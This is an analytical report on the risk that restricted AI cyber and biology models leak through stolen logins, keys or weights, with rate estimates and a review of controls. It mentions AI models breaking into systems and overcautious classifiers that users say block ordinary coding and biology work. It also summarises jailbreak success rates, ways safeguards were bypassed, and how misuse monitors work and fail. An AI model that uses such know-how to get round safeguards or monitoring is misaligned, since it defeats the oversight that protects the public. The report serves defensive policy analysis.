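Anthropic's feedback platforms provide rare large-scale evidence. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors had access to models without biology classifiers over eleven months, and the company's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. If all of them had access for the whole period, the total was about 45,800 person-years of access.

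The true rate could be above zero even though no cases were found. The usual method is to find the rate above which at least one case would probably have appeared. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is exp(−45,800p). That chance drops to 5% when p is about 6.5 in 100,000, or 1 in 15,300, which is the 95% upper bound.

The bound is looser if the contractors had less time or the review was less thorough than this calculation assumes. The table shows several alternative assumptions, all made for this reference.

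| Assumption | Upper bound per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| Access for all eleven months, every case found | 6.5 |
| One ambiguous conversation was really misuse | 10 |
| Access for all eleven months, half of cases found | 13 |
| Access for three months on average, every case found | 24 |
| Access for three months on average, half of cases found | 48 |

Contractors come and go, so the average length of access is probably much less than eleven months. Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins during cyber tests found only three of the four incidents because it missed a set of transcripts.

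The result also depends heavily on what counts as a case. The review looked for harmful biology requests, not for shared or stolen access, and a few contractors took a key through the same platforms. Counting that theft as one event gives a rate of about one per 46,000 person-years, but a single event is consistent with rates from about one per 1.8 million person-years to one per 8,200.

The next table applies each rate to the example of 3,000 users over two years.

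| Evidence | What it counts | Rate per person-year | Two-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig's cases, 1990–2015 | Known espionage by people with clearances | 1 in 2 million | 0.3% |
| Grimes, PRISM and Tuskegee | Public exposure of a secret | 1 in 240,000 | 2.5% |
| Feedback platforms, key theft | One theft by a few contractors | 1 in 46,000 | 12% |
| Feedback platforms, review | Harmful biology requests | At most 1 in 15,300 | At most 32% |
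| Grimes, FBI laboratory | Public exposure of a secret | 1 in 4,100 | 77% |

None of these sources measures the theft of vetted users' logins, which may be the most common kind of leak. A working range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 therefore seems reasonable, though reaching the lower end probably requires protecting logins unusually well.

A developer can narrow the range by monitoring its own programme for leaks. If the three rates in the original example seem equally likely at the start, the chance of a leak in the first year is 41%. After a year without a leak, the highest rate looks implausible and the chance for the next year falls to 15%. If half of all leaks go unnoticed, a year with no detected leak lowers the chance only to 22%.

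### Failures that affect many users at once

The formula treats leaks as independent, but many of the failures at AI companies shared a cause with others. One wrong flag exposed models to all the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and one supplier's test environment led to incidents at three developers. People also draw each other into leaks. Herbig found that 40% of recent espionage offenders were recruited, and that family or friends had recruited 40% of those.

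Shared causes can make a leak either more or less likely than the simple formula predicts. If the users in each organisation all depend on one login system, a thief gets either all 20 accounts or none. If thieves break into each system at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of any leak among the 150 organisations over two years is 3%. If users instead leaked independently at the same rate, the chance would be 45%. The expected number of stolen accounts is 0.6 in both cases, because each leak through a shared login system exposes 20 accounts instead of one.

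Failures of the whole programme add a risk that doesn't depend on the number of users. If they happen c times a year on average, the chance of at least one leak becomes 1 − exp(−(pN + c)t). With a leak rate of 1 in 100,000 per user per year, adding one programme failure every ten years raises the two-year chance for 3,000 users from 6% to 23%. Halving the number of users then reduces it only to 21%. Such a developer would gain more from checking its settings and suppliers than from turning customers away.

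A rate of one failure in ten years may be optimistic. By early December 2026, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cyber programme had run for a combined 18 months or so, and one restricted model, Mythos Preview, is known to have leaked. A single leak is consistent with any rate from about one in 60 years to almost four a year. Mowshowitz thinks someone who claims to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. If he is right, failures outside the user's conversation deserve much of the attention that developers give to jailbreaks.

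### Number of leaks, dwell time and harm

The chance of at least one leak is a poor guide to how long unapproved people would have access. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 3,000 users in the example would cause 0.3 leaks a year on average. If each leak lasted two weeks, like the Mythos Preview leak, unapproved people would have access for about four days in an average year. If each lasted two months, like the exposure of the first xAI key, they would have access for about 18 days. A leak of the weights would have no end date, so averaging it with stolen logins would be misleading.

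Dwell time is also an imperfect guide to harm. Collecting answers for distillation takes time, so ending the access early helps considerably, but a thief who wants one working exploit may need only an hour.

Most leaks may do no serious damage. If one in ten reaches somebody who uses the variant to cause serious harm, the 45% chance of a leak over two years becomes a 6% chance of a harmful one. The one-in-ten figure is this reference's assumption, and there is very little evidence to test it. Anthropic's September finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos covers a period with only one known leak of those models, which involved Mythos Preview. A single harmless leak is likely if one leak in ten is harmful, but it would be unsurprising even if half were.

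The size of the harm is even harder to estimate. For new kinds of biological weapon, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon gets used at 5% to 20% per decade. The high figures multiplied together give a probability 400 times that of the low figures. Mowshowitz considers some of the figures too low. The figures also describe the general danger rather than how much a leaked login would add to it.

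Rare, severe leaks could account for nearly all the expected damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 leaks in 100 cost $1 million each and the remaining one costs $10 billion. The average is then about $101 million per leak, and 99% of it comes from the $10 billion leak. A developer that prevented half of the leaks, but only $1 million ones, would hardly reduce the expected damage.

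## What a leak adds to the other routes an attacker has

The harm from a leak depends on what the attacker could have used instead. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks in a draft severity scale it published in the summer of 2026. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. One example in the draft is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

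The scale also covers how many tasks a jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can learn the technique. A leaked Mythos login would rate as serious on the first two, since it works for many kinds of cyber tasks and takes no skill at jailbreaking. It would rate as less serious on the third, since few people could get one. Its advantage over existing tools is large when the model is new and shrinks as other models catch up.

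### Jailbreaking the public version

A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would make Fable nearly as useful to an attacker as Mythos. Most jailbreaks are much narrower. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

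Fable 5 was also harder to jailbreak than earlier models in tests that Anthropic did not arrange. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The firm had only a few days to test, so 11 is a minimum. Some of the 11 may unlock only minor things.

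In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an uncensored model to rewrite harmful requests automatically and had five other models judge the answers. On cybersecurity requests, the attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. The two Fable figures are hard to compare because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. The judges rated how harmful the text was but did not check whether any exploit worked.

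These results do not extend to every subject or company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The difference came from which safeguards the developer had invested in.

Public claims of a jailbreak can also be misleading. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher posted what appeared to be dangerous answers from the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. The researcher had bypassed the model's own refusals, but doing so does not turn off the separate classifiers.

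If Fable's classifiers divert an attacker to Opus 4.8, the attacker may still get some help by jailbreaking that model. Anthropic accepts this because Opus 4.8 is far behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits. Someone looking for a jailbreak also has to make repeated failed attempts on Anthropic's servers, where the company can see them. Opening new accounts makes the search harder to spot, but an attacker with a login to Mythos would not need to search.

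### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

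AISI's longest test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack. AISI also warned that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

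Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to repeating it. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model's ability to find security flaws had grown faster than expected. It published them two weeks later (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, and Fable 5 scored 83.8. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Fable 5 at exploiting flaws, but it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, one test of this, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

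Sources disagree on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes the two models as similar in their strong ability to build complete exploits on their own. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3's cyber skills six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counted back from August, that gap would place it slightly below Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests also suggest that it has trouble with long attacks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 is probably close to Mythos Preview at single exploits and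 further behind at whole campaigns.

Its safeguards would hardly slow an attacker. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. AISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task but usually complied after a few more tries.

Running an open model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, but an attacker can rent the hardware. As with stolen weights, the developer cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy.

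Much less is known about how far behind open models are in biology, since AISI tested only cyber skills. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than US models, but this is of little use to an attacker if its answers are poor. A leaked variant could therefore keep its advantage for longer in biology than in cybersecurity.

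### Another company's model

The best closed models from different companies often have similar abilities. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. So in late April, an outsider with a login to Mythos Preview could do little more than one who had got past OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5.

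An attacker can use whichever company's model has the weakest safeguards for the task, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable 5's safeguards got in their way. One developer's strict controls do less good when a competitor sells a similarly capable model with weaker controls.

The table compares the routes for cyberattacks. Companies do not appear to publish how often they catch misuse, so the last column is a judgement.

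| Route | Ability | Cost | Time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Mythos login | The highest, with most cyber work unblocked | Often low, since the account's owner pays for use | Days or months to find a login, then none | Low if use resembles the owner's work |
| Jailbreak of Fable | Limited to narrow tasks in the known cases | An account and skilled effort | Over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak | Fairly high during the search |
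| GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months behind the best closed models | Rented or bought hardware | A download and some simple tricks | Almost none by the developer |
| Another company's public model | Sometimes equal to Mythos Preview | An account and some effort | From minutes to many hours | Varies with the company's monitoring |

A leak is most useful to an attacker who wants to run long, complicated attacks soon after a new model appears. For a single exploit of an ordinary flaw, GLM-5.3 is probably good enough and much safer for the attacker to use. Criminals who cannot set up their own hardware might still prefer a stolen login.

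### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on Thursday. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model and that officials suspected a China-linked group of already using the bypass. No evidence of such use has become public.

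On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a security threat. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic thought it could not meet such a short deadline.

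That evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

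Security experts objected within days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it. They also asked for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026). In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could demonstrate individual flaws, but only the Mythos models could turn those demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

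Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work. She warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported a wider fear that developers would try to avoid similar treatment by removing abilities defenders rely on.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by presenting Mythos as too dangerous to release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, compared its publicity to describing a product as a munition. An unnamed official argued that Mythos was more capable than every other model on the market. That argument fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked users from most of the extra cyber ability.

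The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often, much as Moussouris had predicted. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restrictions on coding and basic biology.

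Anthropic's later tests support the experts' view of the bypass. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Stamos reached a similar conclusion after talking to technical staff involved in the dispute.

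The June bypass was a much smaller danger than a leaked Mythos login would have been. Amazon's method got Fable 5 to do one kind of borderline task, and Anthropic could block the method for all users at once. Someone with a Mythos login could have used the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers withheld, without a bypass. Yet the Mythos Preview leak in April, which exposed such abilities, is not known to have led to a similar order.

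The suspension also had a downside for security. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Attackers could keep using open models throughout.

### What defenders gained

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The partners could start on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights became public on 28 August, so if GLM-5.3 counts as a similar tool, the partners had a head start of about 20 weeks, minus the interruption in June.

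It is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws users had patched by 28 August, or how many GLM-5.3 could have found. A comparable total for OpenAI's programme does not appear to be public. The benefit is probably large, since fixing even a fraction of 10,000 flaws in critical software would matter, but nobody can yet weigh it precisely against the risk of a leak.

Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while. Software makers often post the corrected code before users receive the update, and the change shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An exploit of this kind needs only one click from the victim. Finding flaws faster is therefore much more useful if software makers also deliver patches faster.

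### The arguments over selective access

The main argument for trusted access programmes is that the text of a request often doesn't show whether an attacker or a defender sent it, so safeguards that judge the text alone will refuse some honest people and help some dishonest ones. Evžen Wybitul's 2025 paper *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes giving risky answers only to verified users. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by the think tank IAPS, makes a related case for differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders better or earlier tools than attackers. The report argues that some defenders should have access even to abilities too dangerous for general release, so that they can prepare before attackers acquire them.

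The strongest objection to selective access is that a leak could give attackers the same tools as defenders while most flaws remain unpatched. A supporter can reply that a stolen login helps only a few people until the developer closes the account, rather than helping everyone immediately as a release without safeguards would. Selective access can still leave defenders better off despite an occasional short leak, but a leak of the model's weights would remove most of that advantage.

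Critics also worry that a few companies and governments decide who may use these models to defend themselves. Most small hospitals and software projects had to wait while Project Glasswing's first members used Mythos Preview. The June order added to this worry abroad. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity or the internet, and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut off access to it.

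Supporters can reasonably answer that small organisations benefit indirectly when large ones fix widely used software, but those fixes do little for a hospital with its own custom systems. Individuals have also been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier since October. Admitting many more small defenders would help them directly, but it would also create more accounts that someone could steal. Neither shared fixes nor wider admission protects foreign users from a government that cuts off access.

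Others think restriction is pointless once open models have caught up. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, and it didn't need anyone's approval. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

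The best reply to this argument is that restriction only has to give defenders time. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" for strengthening defences, and AISI makes the same point about the months before open models catch up. Each new closed model starts another such period. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one should match Mythos 5 in December 2026 or January 2027 and Mythos 5.2 in May or June 2027. A leak of Mythos 5.2 now would deprive defenders of much of that time, while a leak next summer would add little to what attackers could already download.

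## Which controls reduce leakage

A control can prevent leaks, shorten them, or limit what an unapproved person can do while access lasts. AI developers publish many of their rules for vetted users but few measurements of how well those rules work. Better evidence often comes from government tests and from companies that protect things other than AI models.

### Identity and organisation checks

Identity checks are meant to keep out people who apply under a false name. The applicant usually photographs a government ID and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the document is genuine and whether the faces match. Anthropic can ask for the ID and selfie from individuals who apply for its lowest cyber tier.

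Checking ID documents seems less reliable than matching selfies. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking products on genuine and fraudulent IDs. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Microblink, the only vendor to meet every minimum standard, reports that its product accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 selfie-matching systems met the minimum standards.

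Limiting attempts makes a mediocre check much stronger. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, five attempts give a forger slightly better than even odds of passing the product that accepts 13.8% of forgeries. Reaching similar odds against Microblink's product takes about 79 attempts. OpenAI allows no retries or appeals in its Daybreak verification.

Strict identity checks also reject some genuine applicants. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people tried five products on their own phones. The products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 53.1% of them. Even at the lowest rate, a programme without retries would turn away about one genuine applicant in ten. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. The team collected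 its data in 2023 and 2024, so current products may do better.

Even a perfect document check would miss someone who uses another person's real identity. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how North Korean workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. One worker took export-controlled data from a defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Helpers in the United States set up shell companies with no employees to make the workers look legitimate, and according to the Justice Department, helpers in related cases built fraudulent websites for the same purpose.

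A front company willing to wait could easily satisfy Anthropic's rule that a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year. Anthropic also requires two certified testers and a recent client reference or report, which would be harder to fake. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The verification system itself can also fail. In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its process. One user wrote in a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that OpenAI had approved them for more than a month and then judged them ineligible on the new check. It is unclear which decision was wrong or how many accounts the fault affected.

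Better checks on applicants would not have stopped the people who used Mythos Preview without permission or those who stole API keys, because neither group applied for access.

### Fewer users and expiring access

Admitting fewer users lowers the risk of a leak but denies access to some defenders. Expiry dates on accounts reduce the risk without excluding anyone. If 5,000 users each need a variant for one 90-day project a year, closing their accounts after each project would cut total access from 5,000 person-years to about 1,230 a year. At one leak per 10,000 person-years, expected leaks would fall from 0.5 to 0.12 a year.

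*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators temporary accounts that disable themselves, and limiting each person's permissions to what their role requires. The paper took these controls from other industries and did not measure their effect. The Comet intrusion in October shows why they could help, since the intruder got in with a key from an inactive account.

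Replacing access keys regularly limits how long a stolen key works. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule, a key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average and seven at most. The main drawback of any expiry date is that access may lapse while a security team is dealing with an attack, so renewals have to be quick.

OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. This ends all API access to an old permissive model, but it does not require users of newer ones to show that they still need access.

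### Lifting only the safeguards a user needs

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the clearest published measurement of how much separate tiers restrict a user. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced cyber work, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins, and counted how many they completed.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
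|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests, someone with a stolen Blue login would get almost nothing they couldn't get from the public model. Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own training still makes it refuse.

However, the 2.0% figure exaggerates the protection. On ExploitBench, which asks for a full exploit of a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting, so Sol could do very advanced work when it did not refuse. OpenAI also does not report any attempts to jailbreak the models during the refusal test.

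Narrow tiers frustrate legitimate experts. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less partly because security researchers had complained that its predecessor kept refusing requests. No comparable figures appear to be public for the barrier between cybersecurity and biology, and that barrier matters more for preventing the worst outcomes. In any subject, lifting a safeguard through an account setting is safer than using a password in the prompt, because laboratory attacks have often bypassed such passwords.

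### Login hardware and approved networks

Phishing means tricking someone into giving away a login, usually through a fake website. A passkey replaces the password with a private key that stays on the user's phone, computer or hardware key. At login the server sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature. According to Microsoft, a passkey works only on the site the user created it for, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can use.

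The evidence from outside AI is strong. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, tested attacks on passkeys and concluded that the claim that they resist phishing largely holds. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says that multifactor login, which requires more than a password, can block over 99% of identity-based attacks.

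Microsoft's figure probably reflects mostly bulk attacks, whereas a restricted AI model may attract attackers who choose their victims. In a 2019 study, Google and university researchers found that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. None of the users who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing. In 2018, Google reported that it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring security keys in early 2017.

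OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key since 1 September 2026. OpenAI says organisations follow a separate process. For Daybreak Red, they must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system and the employer can cut off a person's access everywhere at once. The strength of the login depends on how the employer has set up that system.

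A passkey protects a person's login but not an API key, because programs use API keys without a person present to scan a fingerprint. Most of the known thefts involved API keys, and the most direct protection against them is an allowlist, which accepts a key only from approved network addresses. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* makes an allowlist the default for programs that use GPT-6 Cyber, so a key copied from a public code repository should fail from the thief's own computer. OpenAI has not published how often the allowlist blocks anyone.

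The North Korean scheme shows a limit of both controls. The helpers kept hundreds of company laptops in American homes and attached devices that let workers abroad operate them, so logins came from the right machine in the right country. The controls are still cheap for what they prevent. At an assumed $50 each, two hardware keys for each of 5,000 users would cost $500,000. Allowlists take more staff time, especially at organisations whose cloud services change addresses often.

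### Resale and third-party use

OpenAI's ban on resale and Anthropic's limits on work for clients keep the number of people who can prompt a variant close to the number the developer has vetted. They also address leaks that look harmless to the customer, such as adding a useful variant to a product.

Contracts deter firms that have a reputation to lose, but they did not stop the group that resold Azure OpenAI access, or Moonshot, which secretly forwarded requests to Claude. OpenAI supports its ban with a technical setting that prevents an organisation from turning Daybreak on for its default project. This makes it harder to expose the variant to customers by accident.

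The ban on third-party use has a growing exception. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* helps security vendors build the cyber models into their products, and lists Abnormal, Check Point and Cisco among the users. This could bring the models' benefits to many organisations that would never apply for access. But a flaw in any of these products could let an outsider send requests to the model, so the vendor's safeguards matter as much as OpenAI's. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many members break the ban.

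### Retained logs and zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer discards a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they must tightly control who sees their data. But discarding the data makes misuse harder to detect. As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a stolen credential is hard to recognise without comparing its traffic over time.

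Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. The rule applied to business customers of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers in regulated industries objected, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each since designed systems that look for patterns across conversations without letting staff read the conversations.

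Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers and planned to make it broadly available in autumn 2026. The customer can keep logs of its traffic in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its version, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI generally requires for API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

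| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who learns of an alert | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention alone | Nowhere after processing | The developer, from single requests only | Patterns across requests go unseen |
| 30-day retention | With Anthropic | Anthropic | Customers give up some confidentiality |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud, if it chooses | The customer | Storage fees and staff to review alerts |
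| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity | Not published |

EFS sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. This works well when an outsider has stolen a key, because the customer wants to know, but badly when the culprit is the insider who reads the alerts, as Peter Williams would have been at Trenchant. OpenAI's design instead gives the developer enough information to act without the customer's cooperation, although the developer can't see the conversation.

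While EFS was in preparation, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The offer excluded the Mythos models, so vetted users' traffic apparently stayed searchable. Neither company has published how often its system detects real misuse or raises a false alarm.

### Monitoring and second approvals

Monitoring approved users is meant to detect a stolen login, a user who has gone beyond the approved work, or a model that has begun attacking the wrong target. Live monitoring can stop the activity, whereas a review of logs detects it only afterwards. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks actions that need extra permissions before the model carries them out.

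The best public measurement comes from Anthropic, which found that its new live monitors would have stopped all three of the break-ins it disclosed in July. With only three cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. The result may also overstate the monitors' performance because Anthropic built them after studying those incidents.

False alarms largely determine the cost of monitoring. If 5,000 users each hold 20 conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, which take about 17 hours to review at ten minutes each. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

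There is little public evidence that insider-threat programmes at US agencies prevent leaks. Snowden and Teixeira both took secrets after President Obama ordered such programmes. A developer could cheaply apply one lesson from Teixeira's case by giving its partners' staff a way to report concerns to someone outside their team.

Even a good leak-detection programme would mostly flag innocent people. If one in 10,000 users leaks each year, a group of 5,000 will have one leaker every two years on average. A programme that wrongly flags 1% of users each year would flag 100 innocent people in the same period. Its alerts can justify a closer look but not automatic punishment.

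Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before anyone takes a sensitive action. It addresses insiders with unusual powers, such as Schulte at the CIA. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Snowden's leak. The method succeeded in one case in AISI's cyber test, when a maintainer refused a model's malicious code, though this prevented an attack rather than a leak.

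Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to its weights. Approving every request from every vetted user would take far too much work, but requiring a second approval to turn off a classifier would be practical because developers rarely do it. A second approver might have questioned the flag that left 50,000 contractors without biology safeguards.

### Tracing a leak to its source

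A developer can give each partner slightly different content, so that a leaked copy shows which partner it came from. Mistral's watermark may have worked this way. Planted content can also reveal a breach that nobody has reported, as Moore's canary tokens did. A developer could leave a different decoy key in each partner's systems. The key would open nothing, but any attempt to use it would reveal that an intruder had been in that partner's systems.

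Watermarks can sometimes survive distillation. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in favourable conditions, researchers could tell with high confidence that a model had been trained on watermarked answers, even when those answers made up only 5% of its training text. Exploit code is probably harder to watermark than prose because it leaves less freedom in word choice.

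Tracing starts only after a leak has begun, so it helps mainly by ending the leak sooner and by deterring people who expect to be caught. Planting decoys takes little effort. The bigger concern is accusing the wrong person, because a mark identifies the account that received the content, not the person who passed it on.

### Rapid revocation

A developer can shorten a leak of logins or keys by revoking them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists revocation among the powers a developer loses once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

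Suppose a developer cuts dwell time from 14 days, roughly the length of the Mythos Preview leak, to 90 minutes. Fourteen days are 336 hours, so the exposure time per leak falls by

1 − 1.5/336 = 99.6%

A programme that averages 0.3 leaks a year still has 0.3, but unapproved people have the variant for an average of 27 minutes a year instead of 4.2 days. Someone who would have collected 10,000 answers at a steady rate over the 14 days would get about 45 instead.

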